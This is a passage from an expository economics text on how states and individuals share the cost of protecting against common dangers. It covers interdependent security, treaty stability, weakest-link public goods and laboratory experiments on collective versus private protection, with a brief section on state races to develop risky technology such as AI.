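This assumes that the poor state has almost 20 to spend. If it has only 5, the transfer has to be 17, and the rich state gains just 3. If it has less than 2, a self-interested rich state will refuse to help because the transfer would have to be more than the spillover costs it, even though the two states together would save 40 by spending 22.

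A fine of just over 2 would have the same effect as the transfer and cost the rich state nothing, but someone would need the power to impose it. Making the poor state liable for the damage it passed on would also lead it to invest, because it would then weigh 22 against 40. However, fault can be hard to establish, as investigators took many months to work out which bag had destroyed the Pan Am aircraft, and a state that cannot afford precautions is unlikely to be able to afford damages. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) find that insured people invest too little in protection that also helps others. Leaving part of the loss uninsured, or making the insurer of the party at fault pay, partly corrects this.

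### Shielding oneself or paying for others

In the discussion so far, the rich state could stop the spillover only by paying to secure the source. Kunreuther and Heal mention that El Al, the Israeli airline, had another option. When they wrote, it was the only airline that screened bags transferred from other carriers, which protected its own passengers without changing anyone else's risk.

Suppose now that securing the poor state costs 30 and that three rich states have already secured themselves at home. Each still faces a spillover of 20 from the poor state, which will invest only if someone gives it just over 10. Each rich state can instead shield itself from the spillover for 5, which leaves it with an expected loss of 1.

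A rich state acting alone faces a cost of 6 if it shields itself and 10 if it funds the whole transfer, so it shields. When all three rich states do this, their combined cost is 18, including the losses that remain. They could have eliminated the spillover by sharing the cost of a single transfer of 10. The poor state, like the neighbour whom Brooks's anxious islander leaves outside the inner wall, still has an expected loss of 20.

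Sharing would also be stable if the three could arrange it. Each would pay about 3.3, and none would want to drop out if that meant the transfer failed and it had to spend 6 on shielding. But unlike a shield, a share of the transfer works only if the others pay theirs. Suppose that a state which waits for a joint fund gets its money back if the fund fails, but by then has no time to build a shield. Waiting saves it 2.7 if the others pay and exposes it to a loss of 20 if they don't, so it should wait only if it is at least 84 per cent sure that they will. Free-riding is also possible, since two of the states could cover the transfer at 5 each and leave the third to pay nothing.

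Shielding is hard to undo. Once a rich state has its shield, the value it places on securing the poor state falls from 20 to 1, so the three rich states together would pay at most 3 towards a transfer of 10. Their refusal would follow from what they had already spent on shields, though it would look like indifference to the poor state's safety.

Securing the source is not always cheaper for the group. If securing the poor state cost 45, the transfer would have to be 25, and shielding at 18 would be cheaper for the rich states. Shielding would also be cheaper for all four states together, at 38 against 45. But the poor state would still bear its 20 alone, and the rich states would have no reason, based on these costs alone, to compensate it.

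A state that can shield itself can also put pressure on others to invest in protection. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines that screen bags could announce that they will refuse passengers and baggage from airlines that don't. The other airlines would then have a reason to start screening if they could afford it, while those that couldn't would lose business.

### Displacement

Some protection makes neighbours less safe. When a burglar has a choice of houses, a visible alarm on one sends him to another. This shift of an attack from a well-defended target to a weaker one is called displacement.

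Suppose that a burglar will rob one of ten identical houses, chosen at random, and take 1,000. Each household expects to lose 100. An alarm costs 105, so nobody buys one. If one household does buy an alarm, perhaps because its insurer insists, the burglar will choose among the other nine. Each of them now expects to lose 111, so an alarm is worth buying. Each purchase raises the expected loss for the households still without alarms, until all ten have bought one. Together they have spent 1,050 to prevent a loss of 1,000, and no household can safely remove its alarm, because the burglar would rob that house.

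If one of the ten households can't afford an alarm, the other nine spend 945 in total and the burglary still happens. The poor household's expected loss rises from 100 to 1,000.

All this depends on the burglar seeing the alarms. If he can't tell which targets are protected, he has to be wary of all of them, so even unprotected owners benefit. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. It found that in high-crime areas, one more device benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost, but the owner who bought it received less than a tenth of that benefit. Buyers therefore have reason to install too many visible alarms and too few hidden devices.

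### Too much defence and too little action at the source

Economists have studied this imbalance mainly in counterterrorism. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler 2003) compares two games between countries that face the same terrorist group. In the first, a country can strengthen its defences. It gains 6 from doing so but loses 4 through the expense and the risk to its people abroad, and the other country loses 4 because attacks shift there. In the second, a country can strike the group. Each country gains 4 from this, but the one that strikes also loses 6.

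| Payoffs to countries A and B | Neither acts | Only A acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 0, 0 | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |
| Action at the source | 0, 0 | −2, 4 | 2, 2 |

Each country does better by defending itself whatever the other does, so both defend and both end at −2, worse off than if neither had. When the choice is whether to strike at the group, each does better by leaving it to the other, so neither strikes, although both would gain 2 if both did. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, find that governments able to choose either policy, or both, still favour defence, which leaves them worse off than striking at the group would.

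Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global terrorism*, show that a country defends too much when its losses are confined to its interests at home, but too little when terrorism is globalised. Its defences then also protect foreigners on its soil, whose safety its government has little reason to consider. Sandler gives the example of Greece, where a group called 17 November attacked American, NATO and other foreign targets. The group carried out 146 attacks and killed 22 people from 1973 onwards, and the first arrests came only in 2002, after an accidental explosion.

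Good defences at home may not protect a country's citizens abroad. In 2000, 200 of the world's 426 transnational terrorist incidents hit American interests, and none took place on American soil. Sandler takes figures like these as a sign that the United States had deflected attacks abroad without becoming safe. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because terrorists may have preferred American targets overseas for other reasons.

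Another state can also undo action at the source for gain. Lee and Sandler (1989), in *On the optimal retaliation against terrorists*, call such a state a paid rider. It offers terrorists a safe haven in return for their promise to attack elsewhere. Unlike a free rider, which leaves the common protection unchanged, a paid rider reduces it, so other states have less reason to provide any. The Reagan administration accused the Greek government of a tacit bargain of this kind. *Collective versus unilateral responses to terrorism* points out that states outside an agreement to freeze terrorists' assets can likewise undo the work of those inside.

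Few states may act against a shared threat, as the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque in April 1986 shows. It killed three people and injured 231, among them West Germans, Turks and Arabs as well as 62 Americans, but only the United States retaliated, with air strikes on Libya. In the next two weeks, there were at least 42 terrorist incidents, including threats and hoaxes, against American or British interests, about five times the usual number. Yet international terrorist incidents in Europe fell from 218 in 1985 to 156 in 1986. Lee and Sandler judge that the raid reduced terrorism on balance, though a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that it did. If they are right, other countries shared the benefit, while the reprisals fell on the United States and on Britain, from whose bases some of the aircraft had flown.

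Partial cooperation can make matters worse. Sandler considers governments that share intelligence but still decide separately how much to defend. Knowing which country the terrorists prefer to attack helps each likely target deflect the attack, so the race to defend intensifies.

### Adaptive attackers and unknown odds

Kunreuther and Heal treat p and q as fixed, but acknowledge that terrorists may respond to precautions. In the example of the rich state with a cost of 10 and the poor one with a cost of 22, suppose that the rich state's defences displace some attackers to the poor state and raise its p from 0.2 to 0.3. The poor state's expected loss at home rises from 20 to 30, so it will pay the 22 itself, without a transfer, if it has the money. If it doesn't, it remains unprotected and faces the higher expected loss.

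Shields also become less effective as attackers learn to get around them. In the example with three rich states, a shield costs 5 and the whole transfer costs 10, so each rich state prefers a shield only while the loss that gets past it is below 5. If that loss rises above 5, each would rather pay for the whole transfer than buy a shield. But a state that has already bought its shield will pay for the transfer only once the loss exceeds 10.

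The odds are often unknown, as they were at Vinca, and modest disagreements about them can reverse a decision. With p at 0.2, a state whose costs are 12 invests whatever its neighbour does. If its officials put p at 0.1, the thresholds drop to 8 and 10, and it doesn't invest. The case for a cheap transfer depends less on the exact odds. The rich state gains by paying 2 to stop a possible loss of 100 if q is above 0.02, a tenth of the figure assumed. For a transfer of 10, q has to exceed 0.1. States that disagree widely about a danger may therefore still agree to fund the cheapest repairs.

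The game also assumes that a neighbour's investment makes a state's own more worthwhile, which is untrue of some dangers. People who get vaccinated against a contagious disease also protect those around them. If everyone else is vaccinated and the disease can't arrive from outside, the last person has no reason to get the vaccine. Kunreuther and Heal find that even identical people will then divide into some who get vaccinated and some who don't. Similarly, a state whose neighbours have eliminated a disease gains little from its own vaccination programme and can free-ride on theirs.

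## Theory: which states join a treaty and keep to it

A government decides whether to join a treaty and, once it has joined, decides each year whether to do what it promised. No authority above the states can force either choice, so a lasting treaty has to be a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

### Why a heavier penalty can keep states out

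Suppose membership of a treaty is worth 10 to a state before costs, and compliance costs 4. Inspectors catch half of all cheats but wrongly penalise one honest member in ten. Cheating saves 4 but raises the chance of a penalty by 40 percentage points, so a member does better to comply if the penalty is above 10. An honest member expects to gain 6 minus a tenth of the penalty, so a state does better to stay out if the penalty is above 60.

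Any penalty between 10 and 60 therefore both attracts members and stops cheating. If inspectors catch only 30 per cent of cheats and wrongly penalise 20 per cent of honest members, no penalty does both, because it would have to exceed 40 to stop cheating and stay below 30 to attract members. A heavier penalty discourages cheating but also discourages states from joining, whereas better inspection discourages cheating and makes joining more attractive.

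States with weak administrations have the most to fear from penalties, because they may try to comply and fail. If this risk raises a state's chance of a penalty to 30 per cent, it will refuse to join at any penalty above 20, even though a well-run state would accept such a penalty without much worry. A member can also avoid a penalty by leaving the treaty. Canada found it costly to comply with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and withdrew in 2011.

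### Why only three identical states stay in

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett observes that once all states cooperate, each can do even better by free-riding on the rest. He then asks how many states will stay in a treaty despite this.

In the simplest version of the model, n identical states each choose an effort q. Each state's benefit equals the total effort of all n, and its cost is half the square of its own effort. A state acting alone gains 1 from each extra unit of effort, which adds q to its cost, so it stops at q = 1. Treaty members choose the efforts that maximise their joint payoff. If there are k members, each unit of effort brings them a combined benefit of k, so each member supplies k.

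A member's payoff is then k² + (n − k) − k²/2. If it leaves, the other k − 1 members cut their efforts to k − 1 each, and the leaver supplies 1. Its payoff becomes (k − 1)² + (n − k + 1) − 1/2. Staying is at least as good as leaving when

k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0.

This holds only for k between 1 and 3, so at most three states stay in. For ten states, the payoffs are:

| Members | Total effort | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Payoff to a member that leaves |
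|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

All ten states would be far better off if they all joined a treaty than if there were none, but each would gain another 31.5 by leaving it. The larger the treaty, the more effort each member must make, and the more it avoids by leaving. The only penalty for leaving is that the remaining members reduce their effort slightly. With 100 states, a three-member treaty raises total effort from 100 to 106, while the joint optimum is 10,000.

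*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that the limit of three does not depend on the size of the costs and benefits. Doubling the benefit of effort, for example, makes the treaty more valuable but also more demanding, and the two effects cancel out.

### Keeping the promise

A state that leaves the ten-member treaty gets a payoff of 81.5, because the other nine respond by reducing their own effort. A state that stays in and secretly drops its effort to 1 gets 90.5, because the others go on supplying 10 each until they notice. Harstad argues that compliance may therefore be harder to secure than membership.

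The prospect of losing future cooperation can keep a member to its promise. If the treaty collapses for good after one violation, every state then gets 9.5 a year. A state that complies gets 40.5 a year more than that, while one that cheats gets 81 more, but for only one year. Complying is worthwhile if the government gives next year's payoff at least half the weight of this year's. If the others detect only half of all violations, the required weight rises to two-thirds. A treaty among less patient governments has to demand less of them. If next year counts for only a quarter as much as this one, the ten states can sustain an effort of at most 5.5 each.

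When the punishment for cheating is ending the treaty, a large membership helps, because a cheat has more partners to lose. But the partners would also hurt themselves by ending the treaty, so they would be tempted to forgive. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, requires an agreement to be rational for the group as well as for each member, and finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or even 200 can count as small.

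### What the limit of three depends on

Real treaties are much larger than the simple model predicts. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that the average environmental agreement has 25 members and that more than three-quarters have more than five. Economists call this gap the paradox of international agreements, and most explanations drop one of the model's assumptions.

One assumption is that members aim for their joint optimum, but they may settle for less. If each of the ten states gives the others' benefits two-ninths of the weight it gives its own, the treaty requires only 3 units of effort from each member, and all ten can join without any gaining by leaving. Total effort is then 30, compared with 16 under the ambitious treaty that keeps three members, and every state gets a net benefit of 25.5. Harstad uses this reasoning to compare the Kyoto Protocol, under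 which 37 countries accepted binding cuts, with the 2015 Paris Agreement, whose 195 signatories choose their own targets. A large membership may therefore be a sign that a treaty demands little, though a modest treaty can still achieve more than an ambitious one that few join.

The model also assumes that a state considering leaving expects all the others to stay. But a treaty of four is unstable, so a member of a five-state treaty can foresee that its departure would lead another member to leave, reducing the treaty to three. It would then get 15.5 as an outsider, less than the 17.5 it gets as a member, so it stays. By the same reasoning, a treaty of eight holds together because one departure would eventually shrink it to five. The model does not explain why there should be only one treaty. Three treaties of three members each would raise the ten states' total effort to 28.

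Investment between rounds of negotiation can also affect which states join. Climate treaties usually set limits on emissions and leave investment in clean technology to each government. A country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask more of it at the next round. It therefore invests little when that round is near. If one member stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will return. Investment then falls, which harms every country, including the one that stayed out, and so gives it a reason to join. Harstad finds that this incentive can support much larger treaties. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, consider politics within governments instead. Politicians who want restraint in the future but find it hard to practise in office can use a treaty to bind themselves and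 their successors, and more countries then sign.

### States that differ

Differences between states often make a treaty smaller, but can make it larger with transfers. Suppose one of four states values each unit of total effort at 5 and the other three value it at 1, with the same costs as before. If all four join, a unit is worth 8 to them together, so each supplies 8 units.

Without transfers the treaty fails. Each small state would get a net benefit of zero as a member, 7.5 if there were no treaty, and 21.5 if it left and the other three continued. The large state gets 128 as a member and would get 57.5 if it left, because the three small states would then supply only 3 each. It can therefore pay each small state 21.5 to stay, 64.5 in total, and still be better off than if it left, with 63.5. Four identical states could not sustain such a treaty. The large state can, because no other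 state has a comparable interest in the result and would do the work in its place.

However, the treaty produces only 6 more than the four states could get in total by each threatening to leave, so the small states have little room to demand more than they are due.

### Treaties for weakest-link dangers

In *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus find that under the weakest-link rule a treaty among identical states adds nothing if they would reach the best equilibrium on their own. If the states differ, a treaty can raise the level of protection, but only by making the state that wants the least protection provide more than it would choose. That state leaves unless somebody compensates it, so no treaty that raises protection is stable without transfers. If transfers are allowed, at least one stable treaty that raises protection always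 exists.

Which states pay depends on how many want a high level of protection. As in the earlier example of Big and Small, each state's payoff is v ln G minus its own spending.

| Four states | Level without a treaty | Level if all four join | Joint gain | Stable with transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with v = 10, three with v = 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Three with v = 10, one with v = 4 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.6 | No |

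In the first group, the only possible donor knows that the level will fall back to 4 if it leaves. In the second, each of the three donors reasons that if it leaves, the other two will go on paying the weak state and the level will drop only from 8.5 to 8. Caparrós and Finus call the general pattern a paradox, because the differences that make a treaty stable tend to be the ones that leave little to gain from it.

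In the second group, one strong state can still make a treaty with the weak one and raise the level of protection to 7, which yields 7.0 of the possible 7.6. The other two strong states spend more on their own protection to match the new level but pay nothing towards the weak state's, so they gain more than the strong state that made the treaty.

In *The Corona-Pandemic* (2020), Caparrós and Finus apply the result to disease control, where a few countries have strong medical systems and many have weak ones. They conclude that a global treaty may be easier to sustain than a regional one among similar countries. Their conclusion rests on this distribution of medical capacity, not on any measurement of what the countries would pay.

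### Giving money or giving protection

A donor can give the weaker state money or provide protection directly, by sending guards, vaccines or equipment. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) models a rich and a poor state with the same tastes. In one version, the two have 100 between them, and each state's payoff is the square root of the common level multiplied by the money it has left.

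If the poor state has more than a third of the money, the rich one gives nothing. If it has between about 18 and 33, the rich state makes up the difference to 33, and the form of the aid does not matter. A poor state that receives equipment simply buys less of its own. Below 18 the form does matter, as the case of a poor state with 10 shows:

| Aid | Common level | Rich state's payoff | Poor state's payoff |
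|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20.6 | 5 |
| Money | 16.7 | 28.9 | 16.7 |
| Protection in kind | 22.5 | 31.8 | 15 |

The poor state would spend part of any money it received on other things, so the rich state prefers to provide all the protection in both countries itself. The poor state then spends nothing on protection. This raises protection, but the poor state would rather have had the money.

Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, had already compared giving money with giving aid in kind. As Lei and colleagues summarise their result, money can leave both states better off when they are equally efficient at producing protection. The case for money is stronger if the recipient can produce protection more cheaply than the donor. If the recipient has no trained staff, money alone may buy very little. Caparrós and Finus add that giving in kind effectively turns a weakest-link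 problem into a sum problem, since donor and recipient now contribute to the same stretch of wall. The recipient can then free-ride, as the state with 10 does.

### Three remedies and their weaknesses

Some treaties take effect only when a minimum number of states have ratified them. If the ten identical states agree that their treaty needs all ten, each knows that its refusal would leave it with 9.5 instead of 50, so all of them join. But the threat to abandon the treaty if any state refuses is hard to believe. If nine have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine would get 41.5 each by going ahead without it and 9.5 by giving up. They will want to change the rule, and the tenth state, foreseeing this, can refuse to join and expect 81.5. A lower threshold is more credible but allows free-riding. With a threshold of six, the members get 22 each and the four outsiders 39.5 each, so every state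 has reason to wait for six others to ratify. A threshold also does not make members comply after the treaty has taken effect.

Donors can free-ride on each other's transfers, as in the example of the three strong states, and recipients can exaggerate how much they need. In the treaty between one large and three small states, the large state gains 6 after paying each small state 21.5. If each small state convinces the large one that it needs more than 23.5, the large state will reject a treaty that would have benefited everyone. The prospect of payment can also do harm before anyone signs. Harstad cites work showing that transfers can lead to more emissions.

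A club reserves some benefit for its members, such as access to their markets, and so gives outsiders a reason to join. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed linking climate cooperation to trade in this way, with penalties for countries that stay out. Among the ten identical states, the penalty needed to bring in another member grows with the club. An outsider will join a club of three if the penalty for staying out exceeds 1.5, but the last outsider will join a club of nine only if the penalty exceeds 31.5. A larger club can impose a larger penalty because it closes more markets to the outsider, but the penalty per member still has to rise from 0.5 to 3.5. Trade restrictions also hurt the states that impose them, so each member may prefer to leave the punishing to others.

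A club can also shut out poor states. A state that cannot afford the entry standard bears the penalty without having had a real choice, and the penalty makes it even less able to meet the standard. Excluding it does not protect the members from a weakest-link danger, because the excluded state still sets their level of protection. A club that deals with such a danger needs to help poor states meet the standard, which brings back the problems of transfers.

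### States with good protection of their own

A state compares being in a treaty with being outside it, and good private protection makes being outside more attractive. In the stable treaty of three among ten identical states, each member is indifferent between staying and leaving. If one member builds a shield that removes four-fifths of the harm to itself, each unit of common effort is worth only 0.2 to it. Counting only the harm that still gets through, its payoff is 0.3 inside the treaty and 2.2 outside, so it leaves even though the danger to the others has not changed. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where rich states that had bought shields would no longer pay to secure the poor one.

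Private protection can also weaken compliance. Harstad describes a model of climate agreements in which countries may need to limit their spending on adaptation, meaning protection against the effects of a changing climate. A country that has adapted well has less to fear if the agreement collapses, so its promises are less credible. But Harstad also reports that better adaptation in the most vulnerable countries can support an agreement if it makes the members more alike. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the new protection goes to states that were already safe or to those most at risk.

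A well-protected state may still join to save money. If Brooks's anxious islander walls in his own half of a square island, he and his neighbour build five sides in total, the four outer ones and the wall dividing the halves. A joint dike needs only the four outer sides. He will accept a lower joint dike than he would have built for himself if his share of the bill is small enough. Such a state will join only if the treaty is better for it than its own wall, not just better than no protection.

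### Races to develop dangerous technology

The states in these models agree on what they want to prevent. Rivals developing a powerful technology, by contrast, each want to be first, though an accident in either country may harm both. Sharing safety knowledge can increase the danger, even though it would seem an obvious step.

In a simple example, two states could each gain 15 by deploying a new system early, but an accident with either system would cost each state 100. If each system has a 20 per cent chance of an accident, a state's own deployment would cost it 20 on average, so both hold back. Shared safety knowledge then cuts the chance to 10 per cent. Both states now deploy early, and the chance of at least one accident rises from zero to 19 per cent. Each state ends up 5 worse off on average, because neither counted the risk it imposed on the other.

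If the gain from early deployment is 25, both states deploy regardless, and the same knowledge cuts the chance of an accident from 36 to 19 per cent. Sharing therefore lowers the danger between states that are already racing, but may raise it between states that hold back only out of fear. Even in a race, a state will hesitate to share anything that also makes its rival faster.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a different bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up pursuing the most dangerous technology. They model a race of unknown length towards a milestone that brings a large gain to the first state to reach it and a loss to the other. Each discovery along the way brings some benefit, but a few turn out to harm everyone when first deployed. Their main example is AI.

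Cash payments cannot secure this bargain. If the leader promises regular payments, it will stop them once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard knows this from the start. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep it. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

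Whether the leader and the laggard strike the deal depends on the gap between them. When early discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded to drop out. When both the early benefits and the final prize are large, the laggard has to be close enough to make the leader offer a deal, and in some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small. The model leaves out spending on safety. The paper predicts that a laggard's withdrawal would also ease the pressure on the leader to cut corners, but does not show it.

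The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a proposed precedent for an AI treaty. Under it, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, although American security guarantees and other causes also contributed to this. Critics reply that the civilian help spread knowledge useful for weapons. The same objection applies to AI if the discoveries a leader can safely share are hard to separate from those that would help a laggard catch up.

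## Laboratory experiments with unequal players

The models of pooling, self-protection and treaties all assume that players can work out what the others will do. Experimenters test this assumption by giving real money to volunteers, mostly students, putting the money at risk and watching whether they protect it together, alone or not at all.

### When the lowest effort sets the level

Hirshleifer expected players under the weakest-link rule to reach the best equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990) with groups of 14 to 16 people. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others would choose. Everybody earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but anyone who chose a number above the lowest incurred a penalty. The game has seven equilibria, one for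 each number the whole group might choose. Everybody is best off at 7, but the groups failed to settle there.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, traces the failure to strategic uncertainty, meaning players' doubts about what the others will choose. This doubt matters more in a large group, as an example with invented payoffs shows. Suppose a player gains 2 for each unit of the group's lowest number and loses 1 for each unit of his own. Choosing 1 earns him 1 for certain. Choosing 7 earns him 7 if everybody else does the same, but loses him 5 if even one other player chooses 1. So 7 is better on average only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. If each of them is 95 per cent likely to do so, that chance is 95 per cent in a pair but 49 per cent in a group of 15, where the player does better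 to choose 1.

Gillet and Van Vugt report that experiments with two players confirmed Hirshleifer's expectation and those with three largely did too, but that larger groups had trouble. Some economists have since argued that such failures are the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) compared all three aggregation rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. In theory, free-riding should be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn, but showed only partial progress towards the ideal when players chose at the same time, by sealed bid. This difference is consistent with Varian's point that a visible first move removes the bad weakest-link equilibria.

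Every player in the minimum-effort game could afford to choose 7, so doubt about what others will choose can by itself keep protection low. A transfer would not help such a group much, but it might help if one player chose first and the others could see that choice.

### Missing a target

In a threshold game, players risk losing all their remaining money unless their group collects a set amount. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed the original version in 2008 with climate change in mind. They gave each of six players €40 and ten rounds in which to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. A successful fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, so no player got a contribution back. Most groups missed the target.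 Even with a 90 per cent risk, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a rerun of the game.

Some of those failures made financial sense. A player who gives an equal share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything and the risk is 10 per cent, each player keeps €36 on average, so the group is better off failing. At 50 per cent, players average €20 either way. Players do better by succeeding only at 90 per cent, where giving nothing leaves an average of €4.

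*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that most groups fell short by only a small margin, which is the worst possible result. If a group collects €118 at a 90 per cent risk, each player is left with about €2 on average, half of what they would have had by giving nothing. Late starts may partly explain these near misses, because six players can add at most €24 in a round and a group that starts late may be unable to catch up.

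The rerun also gave players unequal starting sums of €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60, assigned at random. The group still had €240 in total and still needed to contribute half of it. Equal contributions of €20 would take everything the poorest player had. If each player gave half, contributions would range from €10 to €30. The paper's title indicates that the players did not share the effort fairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, which used the same kind of game, also found that poor players contributed disproportionately.

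### Paying for one's own protection

These players were safe only if the group succeeded. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, gave theirs a second option, like that of Brooks's islander who walls in his own land. They recruited 160 people at Leiden University in the Netherlands and divided them into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, each player received 10 points, worth €0.80, and could put them into a group pool or a private pool, or keep them. If the group pool reached 160 points by the end, all four players kept their unspent points. A player who filled a private pool also kept their unspent points, but protected nobody else. Players lost everything if neither the group pool nor their own private pool was filled.

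The experimenters varied the price of private protection from 40 points, the same as an equal share of the group's target, to 80. At the highest price, 80 per cent of players ended up solving the problem together, while at the lowest, 99 per cent solved it alone. Those who acted alone at the lowest price lost nothing by not cooperating, since private protection cost no more than an equal share and did not depend on anybody else.

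Groups wasted the most points when private protection was priced in the middle of the range, because some members paid into a common pool while others paid for their own protection. At a price of 60, four players who each protect themselves spend 240 points, while shared protection would cost them 160 in total. On average, groups switched to the shared solution only when private protection cost more than 1.7 times an equal share of the shared cost. Across all prices, a group could have saved an average of 45 points by coordinating.

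Private protection differs from free-riding because players who have paid for their own safety gain nothing from the group's pool. The motives also seem to differ. In a separate task, Gross and De Dreu measured how much each player would give up for a stranger. More generous players put somewhat more into the group pool (a correlation of 0.17) and kept less for themselves, but generosity was unrelated to spending on private protection. Players who had given less than their share when private protection was expensive did not switch to it more readily than others when it became cheap. Some players may have chosen private protection because they feared that others would exploit them or that the group would fail, and others because they liked being independent. Gross and De Dreu acknowledge that their design can't separate these motives, because private protection was safe and the shared solution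 was risky.

In a second experiment, players could punish each other by giving up one point to take three from another player. Punishment often raises contributions in ordinary public goods games, and here too it made groups more likely to reach the shared solution. But it did not reduce free-riding. Players who gave more than their share mostly punished those who were protecting themselves. Those players punished them back, and the groups ended up poorer overall.

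### When only some players can afford it

All players in the Leiden groups had the same amount of money. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) repeated the choice with 200 players in 50 groups of four. In half of the groups, each member received 90 points every round. In the other half, two rich members received 120 points and two poor members received 60. The shared solution cost 180 points, half of the group's total. Private protection cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 points, or was unavailable. Each version lasted ten independent rounds, and players who were unprotected at the end of a round lost whatever points they had kept.

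The table works out what players in an unequal group would keep if private protection cost 65, which only the rich can afford.

| Arrangement | Each rich player keeps | Each poor player keeps | Group keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 45 | 75 | 15 | 180 |
| All four give half of what they have | 60 | 30 | 180 |
| The poor give everything, the rich 30 each | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| The rich protect themselves, the poor go without | 55 | 0 | 110 |

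A rich player is better off under any of the three shared arrangements than alone. But if the group fails to agree, a rich player can still buy private protection and keep 55, while the poor are left with nothing. The rich can therefore credibly threaten to leave, unlike the large ally in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. If the price of private protection falls to 45, the poor can afford it too, but a rich player who buys it keeps 75. This is as much as the rich keep under equal contributions and more than they keep under proportional ones, so the arrangement that leaves the poor best off then depends on the generosity of the rich.

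When private protection was unavailable, groups reached the shared solution 78 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between equal and unequal groups. As private protection became cheaper, cooperation declined in both. At a price of 45, none of the equal groups built the shared solution, and 93 per cent of their members protected themselves. As in the earlier experiment, they lost nothing by this, because an equal share of the shared solution also cost 45. Among the unequal groups, 26 per cent still built the shared solution and only 55 per cent of members protected themselves, so some rich players were paying towards protection that they did not need.

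However, many rich players gave nothing to the common pool. Poor players put in the largest share of their resources, but could not reach 180 without help because the two of them had only 120 between them. They therefore ran the highest risk of losing everything. Rich players also used the option of private protection to put pressure on the poor. They withdrew support when the poor contributed less, and the poor contributed more when only the rich could afford private protection.

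The gap between rich and poor players widened as private protection became cheaper. How well the poor did depended largely on whether they happened to be grouped with rich players who cared more about other people's welfare, because those players gave more. Equal groups learned over the rounds to reach the shared solution when private protection was expensive, but unequal groups improved only when it was unavailable.

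### The same choice in 34 countries

Those experiments used students in the Netherlands. In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with 7,504 university students in 1,876 groups of four. Two members of each group started with 120 units and two with 80. They had ten rounds to fund a shared solution costing 160 units or a private one costing 60, and could invest up to 20 units a round. Poor players could afford the private solution in this game, but it took three-quarters of their units.

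A group that used only the shared solution would have kept 240 units, and one whose members all protected themselves would have kept 160. The average group kept 86, and only 15 groups kept the full 240. Groups usually reached the shared solution (1,151 did), but in 80 per cent of those groups at least one member had also bought private protection. On average, a group put about 139 units into the common pool and at least 113 into completed private protection, although 160 units in the common pool would have made everybody safe.

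Groups that split between private protection and the common pool did worst. Groups in which nobody bought private protection kept an estimated 167 units, compared with 54 where three members bought it and 76 where all four did. A player who buys private protection leaves less money for the common pool, and the last one or two players relying on the pool may lose everything.

In every country, rich players bought private protection more often than poor ones (62 per cent against 32 per cent overall). Before the game, players thought it fair for the rich to give 42.7 per cent of their wealth to the common pool and the poor 40.3 per cent. Those contributions would have raised about 167 units, just enough. The poor actually gave 39.8 per cent and the rich only 31.3 per cent. By the end, 15.7 per cent of poor players had no protection, compared with 6.4 per cent of rich ones.

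Rich players started with 60 per cent of the wealth at risk but supplied only 54 per cent of the common pool, which is close to the opposite of the exploitation hypothesis. The game does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns protection where members' contributions add up and nobody can replace the shared protection at home. But it suggests that a rich member with a good private alternative may pay less than its share of the benefit, even though it has the most to lose.

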